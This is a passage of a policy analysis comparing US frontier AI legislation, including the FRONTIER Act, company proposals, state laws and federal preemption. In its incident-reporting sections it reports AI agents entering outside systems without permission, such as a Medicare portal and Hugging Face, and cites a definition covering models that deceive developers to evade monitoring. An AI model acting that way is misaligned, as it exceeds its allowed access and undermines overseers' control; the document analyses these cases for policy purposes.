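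The evidence also got uneven treatment. Michael's technical worries applied to any vendor's model, and the government conceded as much, yet they counted only against Anthropic. The majority's reading of FASCSA could make this worse. The judges cited Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude. Other frontier developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so on a broad reading the Pentagon could designate any of them, and would choose which. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would qualify too. (A later court could narrow the rule by requiring an actual dispute over a contract, which Anthropic and the Pentagon had.)

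The 2010 statute also requires the secretary to consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The California record does not show what less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered, and the government conceded procedural errors. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials make a similar complaint about FASCSA, that Hegseth announced his conclusion before supplying his reasons. The D.C. Circuit majority excused the lack of earlier process because the matter was urgent, with war against Iran beginning within days.

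A written procedure evidently offers limited protection if officials can bypass it by claiming urgency. Officials regulating frontier AI will often be able to plausibly claim an emergency, so uniform rules must also set the test for declaring one and the procedure to follow during it.

### Ways to draw the line

Legislators can remove some discretion by defining coverage with something people can count. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model, is the usual choice. Engineers estimate it for a standard language model by multiplying its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 35 trillion tokens needs

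6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

That is just over the threshold in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. A company can do this calculation before training, and an auditor can check it against the company's computing records. The bill covers a developer as soon as it begins a training run of that size.

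Training compute is a flawed basis for deciding which developers are covered because it does not measure what a model can do. Better algorithms and data let a later model match an earlier one with fewer training operations. A model's abilities also depend on the tools people connect to it and how long it works on a problem.

Anthropic's policy framework covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending a year. These thresholds exempt startups and university groups, and accountants already know how to measure both amounts. But a company's finances are only loosely related to how dangerous its models are, since a rich company may train mediocre ones.

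The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers using both compute and money. The amounts cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliated companies, so a conglomerate cannot avoid a tier by putting its lab in a subsidiary.

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
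| Large frontier developer | Same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register |
| Very large frontier developer | Same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed outside body for continuing assessment |

Spread over three years, the upper revenue threshold comes to about $1.7 billion a year and the lower one to $17 million. Anthropic's $500 million threshold falls between them. More importantly, Anthropic's framework covers a company that passes either financial test, whereas a developer must pass both to reach a higher tier of the bill. A lab that spent $30 billion over three years and had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier.

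The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, presumably to stop the agency from extending the regime to small firms without Congress. This restriction is hard to reconcile with another instruction in the same subsection, which requires Commerce to set the thresholds where they best capture the developers that pose catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in efficiency. Those advances may let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold, and Commerce could not then lower the threshold to cover it.

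Coverage can also depend on a model's measured capabilities instead of a proxy. Under the June 2 executive order, a model counts as a covered frontier model if its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A capability rule follows the danger most closely, but somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rule applies to it. Results also vary with the tester's skill, time and tools, so two honest laboratories may disagree about a borderline model. If the threshold is secret, a developer may be unable to tell in advance whether its model is covered.

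### Three invented developers

Suppose three labs are about to release models. Over the past three years, Alder, the largest, has taken in $9 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development. Last year it took in $4 billion and spent $6 billion. It trained its model with 6 × 10^26 operations, and the model is strong at cyber tasks.

Birch has investors but no revenue, and spends $800 million a year, or $2.4 billion over three years. It trained a mathematics model with 600 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.8 × 10^26 operations. The model's results on cyber tests are unremarkable.

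Cedar earns $15 million a year and has spent $150 million in three years. It trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the compute threshold. The model breaks into test networks about as well as Alder's.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | No | No |
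| FRONTIER Act tiers | Very large | Lowest tier | No |
| Measured cyber capability | Yes | No | Yes |

Every rule covers Alder, but Birch's treatment varies by rule. If Birch raised its spending to $1.1 billion a year, Anthropic's financial test would cover it, while its tier in the FRONTIER Act would not change until it had also earned more than $50 million over 36 months. As long as Birch kept its models inside the company, it would not have to publish a release report, though it would still have to report serious incidents such as losing control of a model.

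Cedar is the awkward case, because its model can do what Alder's can and yet only the capability rule catches it. Much depends on how Cedar built the model. The compute count under the bill includes the original training run along with any later changes a developer makes to an existing model. If Cedar had adapted another company's open-weight model from above the line, it might count as a frontier developer after all. (The text could be clearer about whether Cedar would need to have done the original training itself.)

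Legislators could combine the rules and cover any lab that either trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or has a model that passes the capability test. That would cover all three labs, but the government would still need a way to identify Cedar. It could require a cheap standard cyber test for every model trained with more than 10^25 operations and impose further duties only on developers whose models pass. More firms would then have to deal with the government, but most would only have to submit a test result. Some dangerous models might still fall below the 10^25 threshold.

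### The case against strict uniformity

Officials can apply a uniform test and still account for the differences in risk that critics may cite against a single set of rules. A model that 40 vetted companies use to repair their own software poses a different problem from the same model on a public website. Officials can consider who has access, what the model can do and what an attacker would gain, and reach different answers for different deployments. They only have to ignore what has no bearing on the danger, such as whether they like the company. No written test is likely to anticipate every risk, so officials will need some room for judgment about new ones. A common procedure matters most in those cases, because it constrains officials when the test gives little guidance.

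Compliance also takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If an outside audit cost $2 million, that would be 0.05% of Alder's revenue last year and about 13% of Cedar's. The tiers in the FRONTIER Act address this by requiring audits only of large developers, which works well as long as small developers have less dangerous models. For a case like Cedar, legislators could scale the duties instead of waiving them all. Cedar might have to report any theft of its model and publish a contact for people who find vulnerabilities, while the government paid for the testing. Protecting the model from theft might still cost more than Cedar could afford, and driving Cedar out of the market would reduce competition, but a stolen model can do the same damage whatever its developer earns.

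An order to withdraw a model would stop a hosted service but leave an equally capable open-weight model in circulation, and users might switch to it. Officials can still treat the two alike before release. Under the bill, publishing weights counts as deployment, so the developer must file the same report as a company that opens a hosted service. A uniform test should also account for the fact that an open-weight release is irreversible, which may mean holding such models to a stricter standard of evidence beforehand.

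The rules would be even harder to enforce against foreign developers. The bill covers any entity operating in "interstate or foreign commerce," which would arguably include a Chinese company whose model Americans use. Breaking its transparency and reporting rules carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. But the government may struggle to collect from a company with no American assets, and American developers would then bear costs that some of their competitors avoid. Congress could partly address this by placing duties on the American cloud companies that host foreign models, though those duties would not cover people who run downloaded copies on their own machines.

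Foreign models affect what a restriction on any American lab can achieve, but they are not a reason to treat American labs differently from one another. In Anthropic's comparison, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Officials who want to know what an attacker gains from an American model therefore have to test foreign models too, whether or not they can regulate them.

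## Setting the standing duties of developers

The federal proposals and state laws draw on much the same list of standing duties for the developers they cover: a safety framework, a report on each new model, protection of model weights, outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They differ more in who checks compliance and how soon the government learns of problems.

The most detailed federal text is the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. Two companies have written alternatives. Anthropic (2026) published recommendations called the Advanced AI Framework in June, and by October it was circulating a draft bill based on them, which Politico obtained. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a shorter blueprint based on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. None of the federal texts is settled. Anthropic has promised to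 rewrite its draft's wording on state law, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another bill but had not released its text.

| Text | What it is | Developer's deadline for reporting an incident | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yearly audits; for the largest developers, licensed assessors who must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours |
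| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked draft, October 2026 | Reports go to Commerce; the June framework allows 15 days | Registered evaluators who must report an imminent risk within 72 hours; whistleblower protection |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal, June 2026 | Reports required, no deadline proposed | Yearly audits; whistleblower protection |
| SB 53 | California law | 15 days; 24 hours in urgent cases | Confidential risk summaries for the state; whistleblower protection |
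| RAISE Act | New York law | 72 hours | Published safety framework; no whistleblower clause |
| SB 315 | Illinois law | Reports required | Yearly outside audits |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | EU law with a voluntary code | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Safety frameworks

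A safety framework is a company's written plan for judging when a model is too dangerous to use or release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must publish one within a year of enactment or within 90 days of becoming a large developer, whichever is later. The framework must state the company's risk thresholds, how it tests models against them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company reviews the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish a justification within 30 days after the change, so it could loosen a commitment before explaining why.

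The company must also comply with its own framework, and each day of a violation can cost it up to $1 million, which gives it a reason to promise little. SB 53 has this weakness. It sets no particular standards and only requires developers to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, as a California State Assembly committee analysis explains. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by ordering Commerce to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

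Anthropic would require each company to name a responsible corporate officer and certify its compliance annually, with penalties for material misrepresentation. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the company's draft bill never lets the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. He considers this indefensible because only Congress could then strengthen the rules, and Anthropic itself expects AI to advance quickly.

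There is a case for Anthropic's caution. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that rulemaking and emergency shutdown are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. The June order makes that a realistic worry. But rulemaking is the less dangerous of the two powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to make its rules through public notice and comment, and the minimum requirements would apply to every large developer. An official would therefore find it much harder to target one company with such a rule than with an emergency order.

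### Reports on each new model

The FRONTIER Act requires even the smallest covered developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model. The report describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and how much outsiders took part. A substantial modification, such as releasing the weights or adding a fine-tuning feature, requires a new report if it calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk.

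The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it has to describe and justify each redaction and send Commerce the full version. If it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it can send the report to Commerce and delay publication. The release of Mythos 5 might have qualified for this delay. The bill prohibits knowingly false or misleading statements in these reports, but it excuses a statement that was reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

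Anthropic's framework has a narrower trigger for publishing a system card. A company would publish one when it gives general access to a model that is materially more capable than its earlier models in one of the listed risk areas, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The second condition is useful because weaker safeguards can make a model more dangerous to the public even if it is no more capable.

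The framework also requires a broader risk report every six months, which must cover any internal models that are substantially riskier than those on sale. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally send Commerce a confidential summary covering internal use every three months. SB 53 also provides for confidential summaries, which go to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. A law could reasonably require both a published assessment, which outsiders can criticize, and a confidential summary, which can include details that would help an attacker.

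### Security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring, so all the federal proposals address theft. The FRONTIER Act does so briefly, requiring a large developer's framework to describe how the company protects unpublished weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. The bill sets no technical standard, so the strictness of the duty would depend on Commerce's minimum requirements.

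Anthropic's framework is much more thorough. A developer would have to protect its whole development environment, including its training systems and the access it gives to trusted partners, against both outsiders and its own staff. It would describe its security program publicly in general terms and give the agency detailed documents on request. It would hire people to attack its defenses regularly, and tell the agency what categories of problem they found and whether it had fixed them. Outside evaluators with special access would need comparable protection, since a thief could otherwise steal the model from them. Hashim, who dislikes most of the draft bill, counts its security provisions among its improvements on the FRONTIER Act.

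OpenAI's blueprint calls for protection against hackers and insiders, but only for unreleased weights. That limit makes sense if "unreleased" means weights the company has not published. If it means models the company has not launched, the duty would end just as a hosted model came into wide use, even though its weights would still be secret. A statute should define "unreleased" weights as unpublished ones.

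### Outside audits

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of outside review, because a developer could faithfully follow a bad framework. In one, every large developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it has substantially complied with its own framework. The developer pays for the audit, but the fee may not depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

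The largest developers also hire an independent verification organization, an assessor licensed by Commerce, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The legal test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor reports to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to state how it will correct any problems, and the assessor has seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. A summary reaches Commerce within 30 days of the original report. If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the assessor must issue a supplemental report within seven days.

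Anthropic's draft would use evaluators who register with Commerce. Hashim reports that they can certify themselves, with no standards or licensing. Bullock predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's own June framework warned about "evaluator shopping" and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Bullock credits the draft with better provisions on auditors' access to information and with employing them continuously. A continuous auditor may notice problems that an annual visit would miss, but this does little good if developers choose auditors who ask few questions.

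Both bills require outside evaluators to warn Commerce of an imminent danger within 72 hours, but they count the 72 hours from different events. In Anthropic's draft, the period begins when the assessment is completed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of a two-month review could apparently wait until the end to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor must refer the matter as soon as practicable, and no later than 72 hours after determining that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's wording is better, though an assessor could still delay making the determination.

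More basically, nobody has settled how to do this work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for relying on evaluations, comparable reports and audits whose methods do not yet exist. OpenAI would have CAISI develop standards and certify the assessors. The FRONTIER Act has each license applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods, and Commerce must find every element of the plan adequate. If no applicant has adequate methods, Commerce can license nobody. The largest developers' duty to hire an assessor starts only after Commerce issues the first license, so it might not begin for years.

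The technology industry has a different objection, which is that audits could expose trade secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group, told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June discussion draft, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, could put them at risk. The bill lets a developer require auditors to read documents on its premises and does not stop it from banning note-taking, which should address most of this concern. Some companies accept audits in principle. OpenAI urged Massachusetts legislators to consider a yearly third-party audit like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

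### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a problem that their company has left out of its reports. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous internal channels, prohibit retaliation against people who report to the government in good faith, and ban contract terms that restrict such reports. OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who raise credible concerns about severe risks, safety failures or violations of law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it described the bill as protecting reports of violations and of specific and substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risk.

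The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower clause. Employees, like any member of the public, could use the bill's confidential mechanism to report incidents to Commerce, but the bill would not stop their company from firing them for it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found whistleblower protection in most of the state and international frameworks it compared, though not in RAISE. The omission from the House bill is hard to justify, since protecting these employees would cost the government little and help it check everything else that companies report.

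In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company's draft bill includes its own protections and leaves states free to pass whistleblower laws.

### What counts as an incident

The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorized modification or removal
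- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk (unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior)

The second item covers very little. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted in November that no incident the leading labs had recently disclosed had caused harm on that scale. Under this item alone, the government would have received no reports in a year when AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so most reports have to come under the other items.

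Anthropic's framework uses a similar list with two important changes. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition that SB 53 also imposes. The theft item covers copying weights out or maliciously modifying them, but not access by itself. A developer that found an intruder in the system holding its weights, with no sign of copying or tampering, would have to report under the FRONTIER Act but not under Anthropic's definition. The House wording is safer because it would be hard for the developer to be sure that no weights had been copied out.

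The EU AI Act defines harm more broadly. Serious incidents under the Act include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. There is no minimum number of victims. The code of practice gives developers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

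The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the June discussion draft, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act* points out. The 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

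A short deadline gets reports to the government sooner but makes them worse, because engineers may need a week to work out what an agent did. The bill partly solves this by letting developers amend a report after filing it. They could send a few facts within three days and the analysis later.

### Testing the deadlines on the Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew in August and reported it to the government on September 10. Suppose that OpenAI learned of the access in August, and that every text in the table had been in force and treated the event as an incident. The table also includes a draft by Representative Nathaniel Moran, which would give developers seven days to report, according to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*.

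| Time allowed | Where the deadline comes from | Due date if OpenAI learned on August 1 | Due date if OpenAI learned on August 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | FRONTIER Act, RAISE Act | August 4 | September 3 |
| 5 days | EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 6 | September 5 |
| 7 days | Moran's draft | August 8 | September 7 |
| 15 days | SB 53, Anthropic's framework | August 16 | September 15 |

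A report on September 10 would have missed every deadline except the last, which OpenAI would have met only if it learned of the access on August 26 or later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the report would have been between seven and 37 days late, with a maximum penalty of $7 million to $37 million. Even $37 million is less than 1% of the $5 billion in revenue a company must exceed to enter the bill's top tier. Anthropic's proposal to scale penalties with global revenue would matter more to a company of that size.

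But the event may not have been reportable. Getting into a portal does not by itself injure anyone, so the 15-day reporting period under SB 53 and Anthropic's framework would probably never have started. OpenAI's blueprint would cover the event as "dangerous model behavior," but only if the model had been deployed. If the agent had been running in an internal test, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face, the blueprint would not have required a report.

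The FRONTIER Act has the best chance of covering the case, through its item on loss of control, but it does not define the phrase. OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because its staff could have switched the agent off at any time. Commerce could answer that a company does not control an agent if it takes two months to find out what the agent did. I think Commerce would have the better argument, but a company deciding whether to report would have to guess whether the item applied.

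The reporting deadlines also don't cover the time between June and August. They all depend on what the developer knows, so a company that rarely reads its logs gets more time than one that checks them daily. A law could address this by requiring developers to record what their agents do outside the company's systems and review those records within a fixed period. The FRONTIER Act also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim. The developer's report goes to Commerce, which must restrict access to staff who need to know, but the portal's operator would need the information to close the security hole.

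### The precedent of the 2022 law

Congress faced a similar problem with ordinary hacking. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires operators of services such as power and water to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress described the kinds of effects that should make an incident reportable, such as a substantial loss of a system's confidentiality or availability, and left the exact definition to CISA.

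This division of labor is appealing for AI because Congress cannot foresee what agents will do in two years, but it can be slow. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version. Operators have no duty to report under the law until a final rule takes effect. The FRONTIER Act avoids that delay by defining incidents in the statute, but it does not explicitly instruct Commerce to clarify what "loss of control" means.

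Congress could combine the two approaches. The statute would list a few clear cases that companies must report from the start, and Commerce could add others by rule. One such case might be an agent that enters an outside system without the owner's permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would cover both the Medicare portal and Hugging Face without requiring anyone to decide whether OpenAI had lost control. It would also cover trivial events, such as an agent opening a page its instructions prohibited, so Commerce might let companies report minor cases together each quarter. If the definition were broad and every case had a three-day deadline, companies would probably file many useless reports to protect themselves, and officials might overlook the few that mattered.

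### Weaknesses that nobody has exploited

The flaw Amazon found in Fable 5 would not have counted as an incident under any of these definitions. Nobody had stolen weights or suffered harm, Anthropic had not lost control of the model, and the model had not deceived the company. A few other clauses come close to requiring developers to pass on vulnerabilities or take reports from outsiders.

The FRONTIER Act requires each model report to include a way for individuals to contact the developer. This is the closest the bill comes to an intake channel, but an email address would satisfy the requirement. The bill does not require the developer to acknowledge a message, investigate it or reply. The public can also report to Commerce, but only about critical safety incidents. Commerce must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. SB 53 would also let members of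 the public report incidents, according to NBC News' *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures*.

Under the House bill, Commerce might learn of a vulnerability indirectly, through the assessors. An assessor that learned of a jailbreak serious enough to undermine an earlier favorable assessment would have to send Commerce a supplemental report within seven days. But the developer would only have to provide information on request, and an assessor that does not know about a jailbreak is unlikely to ask about it. The quarterly summaries would not fill this gap, because they cover a developer's internal use of its models and not what outsiders can do with a public model.

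Anthropic's framework comes closest to requiring reports of unexploited weaknesses, because developers would have to tell the agency about penetration tests. But the tests cover weights, training systems, algorithmic secrets and insider threats, so a jailbreak of a model's safeguards would not be covered. The agency would also receive only categories of findings and the progress of repairs, too little to reproduce a flaw or check a rival's model for it. OpenAI's blueprint includes no such duty and no channel for receiving reports. It does call for legal certainty so that developers can share threat intelligence with one another, which would allow but not require them to pass on a jailbreak.

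The state laws follow the same pattern. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Europe, the code of practice mentions reporting channels and bug bounties for monitoring models after release, but the EU's reporting deadlines apply to serious incidents. Even the 2022 law on critical infrastructure collects details of a vulnerability only in reports of attacks that used it.

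Moran's draft would instead require developers to tell Commerce about dangerous capabilities as well as breaches and incidents. Commerce would then alert Congress within 48 hours in the most serious cases. However, the dispute in June was about a hole in the safeguards around a capability, not a new capability.

Legislators have some reason to hesitate before requiring developers to report every jailbreak. OpenAI searches for jailbreaks of its own models automatically, and a company that reported every minor success from such a search would overwhelm Commerce. The requirement might also lead it to search less. A central collection of working jailbreaks would be worth stealing. These are good arguments for limiting the duty to serious findings and keeping the details out of the first notice, but not for omitting the duty entirely.

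## Fitting federal rules to state law

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers, so Congress would have to decide what happens to their laws. The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution puts valid federal law above state law. A federal law can displace a state law expressly or by implication, which lawyers call preemption.

In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws the statute displaces. It can set a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which bars only weaker ones.

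A federal statute that never mentions state law can still displace it by implication. This usually happens through conflict preemption, in which a court sets aside a state rule because nobody could obey both laws or because the state rule would obstruct what Congress wanted to achieve. The first test is hard to meet. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Supreme Court found no conflict between federal rules that treated certain avocados as mature and a California rule that barred their sale, since growers could satisfy both by leaving the fruit on the tree longer. The obstruction test is easier to meet, as in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where the Court blocked a state lawsuit that would in effect have required airbags because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices.

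### Preemption without a statute

A regulation can displace state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it. An executive order that no statute authorizes only instructs federal officials, and a policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, so neither binds the states.

President Trump turned to these weaker instruments after Congress rejected a stronger one, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes that November.

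President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Its main provisions directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws and called for withholding some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates existing federal law or the Constitution, and a state that loses money can argue that Congress never attached this condition to it. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

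In its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress limit states' power over AI. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states should not regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate, or penalize developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. States could still enforce general child-protection laws. The limit on penalties could matter a good deal for jailbreaks, because a state might otherwise hold a developer liable for weak safeguards that a criminal bypassed.

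On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that the law conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. This nearly restates ordinary conflict preemption. But it is hard to identify a federal scheme that such a law would conflict with, since the FTC mainly enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and Congress has set no duties for AI developers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot do so, though a court could still adopt the FTC's reasoning.

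However, executive pressure may work even without legal force. Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a milder law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither case proves that the pressure decided the outcome.

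### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

A statute could do what the order and the policy statement cannot. In the text that Obernolte and Trahan put before the U.S. House of Representatives in July, section 9(b) forbids states and local governments to adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- **Transparency:** what a developer discloses about how it manages and tests for catastrophic risks, and about related features of a model.
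- **Outside review:** audits, certification, registration and access to models or weights, where these concern catastrophic risk.
- **Incident reporting:** notices to any government body about safety or security incidents, or about other events that bear on a model's potential for catastrophic harm.

The sponsors aimed the clause at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names all three. The word "new" may still cause litigation. California could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new, and the summary would not settle the matter because it is not part of the bill.

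The ban on state incident-reporting requirements covers more than the federal duty that would replace them. It includes any "material failure of a safety mitigation," which fairly describes a serious jailbreak, but the bill's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most jailbreaks. States therefore could not require developers to report them, and Commerce would not receive reports of them either. Congress could avoid this gap by limiting the ban to the kinds of report that federal law requires.

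A similar gap affects small developers. Federal duties begin at 10^26 training operations, while section 9 protects any company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless it only deploys one. Cedar, the hypothetical small lab whose model is good at breaking into networks, would not have to tell Commerce if someone stole its weights, and its home state could not require it to report the theft. The state might be freer to require a safety plan, because the other two areas concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by reference to frontier models.

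Four savings clauses list the powers states keep. States may enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, which probably include ordinary negligence law. They may regulate the businesses and people who use AI, such as through privacy or civil rights law, if they add no duties for developers about building, testing or releasing models. They may also protect minors and set terms for their own purchases of AI. No clause mentions state whistleblower laws, but these would probably remain in force because the areas closed to states concern disclosures and reports by the developer, not by its employees.

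States could also help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for the same penalties as the U.S. attorney general. A federal suit over the same violations would take precedence.

The July text sets no time limit on this ban, though critics still say it has a three-year limit. That limit comes from the Great American AI Act, the June 4 discussion draft. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, section 121 of that draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The draft's federal transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time.

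The July ban would last until Congress repealed it, but it covers less than the June draft. Trahan's office said the June draft would displace AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Section 9 covers training disclosures only if they relate to catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 would probably survive the July ban.

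### Trahan's November outline

On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would turn section 9(b) into "floor preemption," meaning the bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may advance the bill without him. She had not released the full text by November 29.

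The missing text matters because "more protective" is hard to apply. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours, but it also protects whistleblowers. A court comparing whole laws would have to weigh the longer deadline against the whistleblower clause. Comparing one duty at a time would be easier, and California could keep its whistleblower clause while losing its deadline. But even a single duty could be stricter in one respect and looser in another, for example if a state required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injure someone. The bill would need to specify how to compare such rules and whether Commerce or a court decides.

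### A 24-hour state deadline and a 72-hour federal one

Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that an intruder has copied a model's weights. State law requires a report to state officials within 24 hours, and federal law requires one to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Both laws define the incident the same way, and nobody is in physical danger. The last column of the table shows what would change if the state allowed 15 days instead.

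| Type of preemption | State deadline of 24 hours | State deadline of 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, as in section 9(b) | Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday; no state report | Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday; no state report |
| Floor | State by 9 a.m. Tuesday; Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday | Commerce by 9 a.m. Thursday; no state report |
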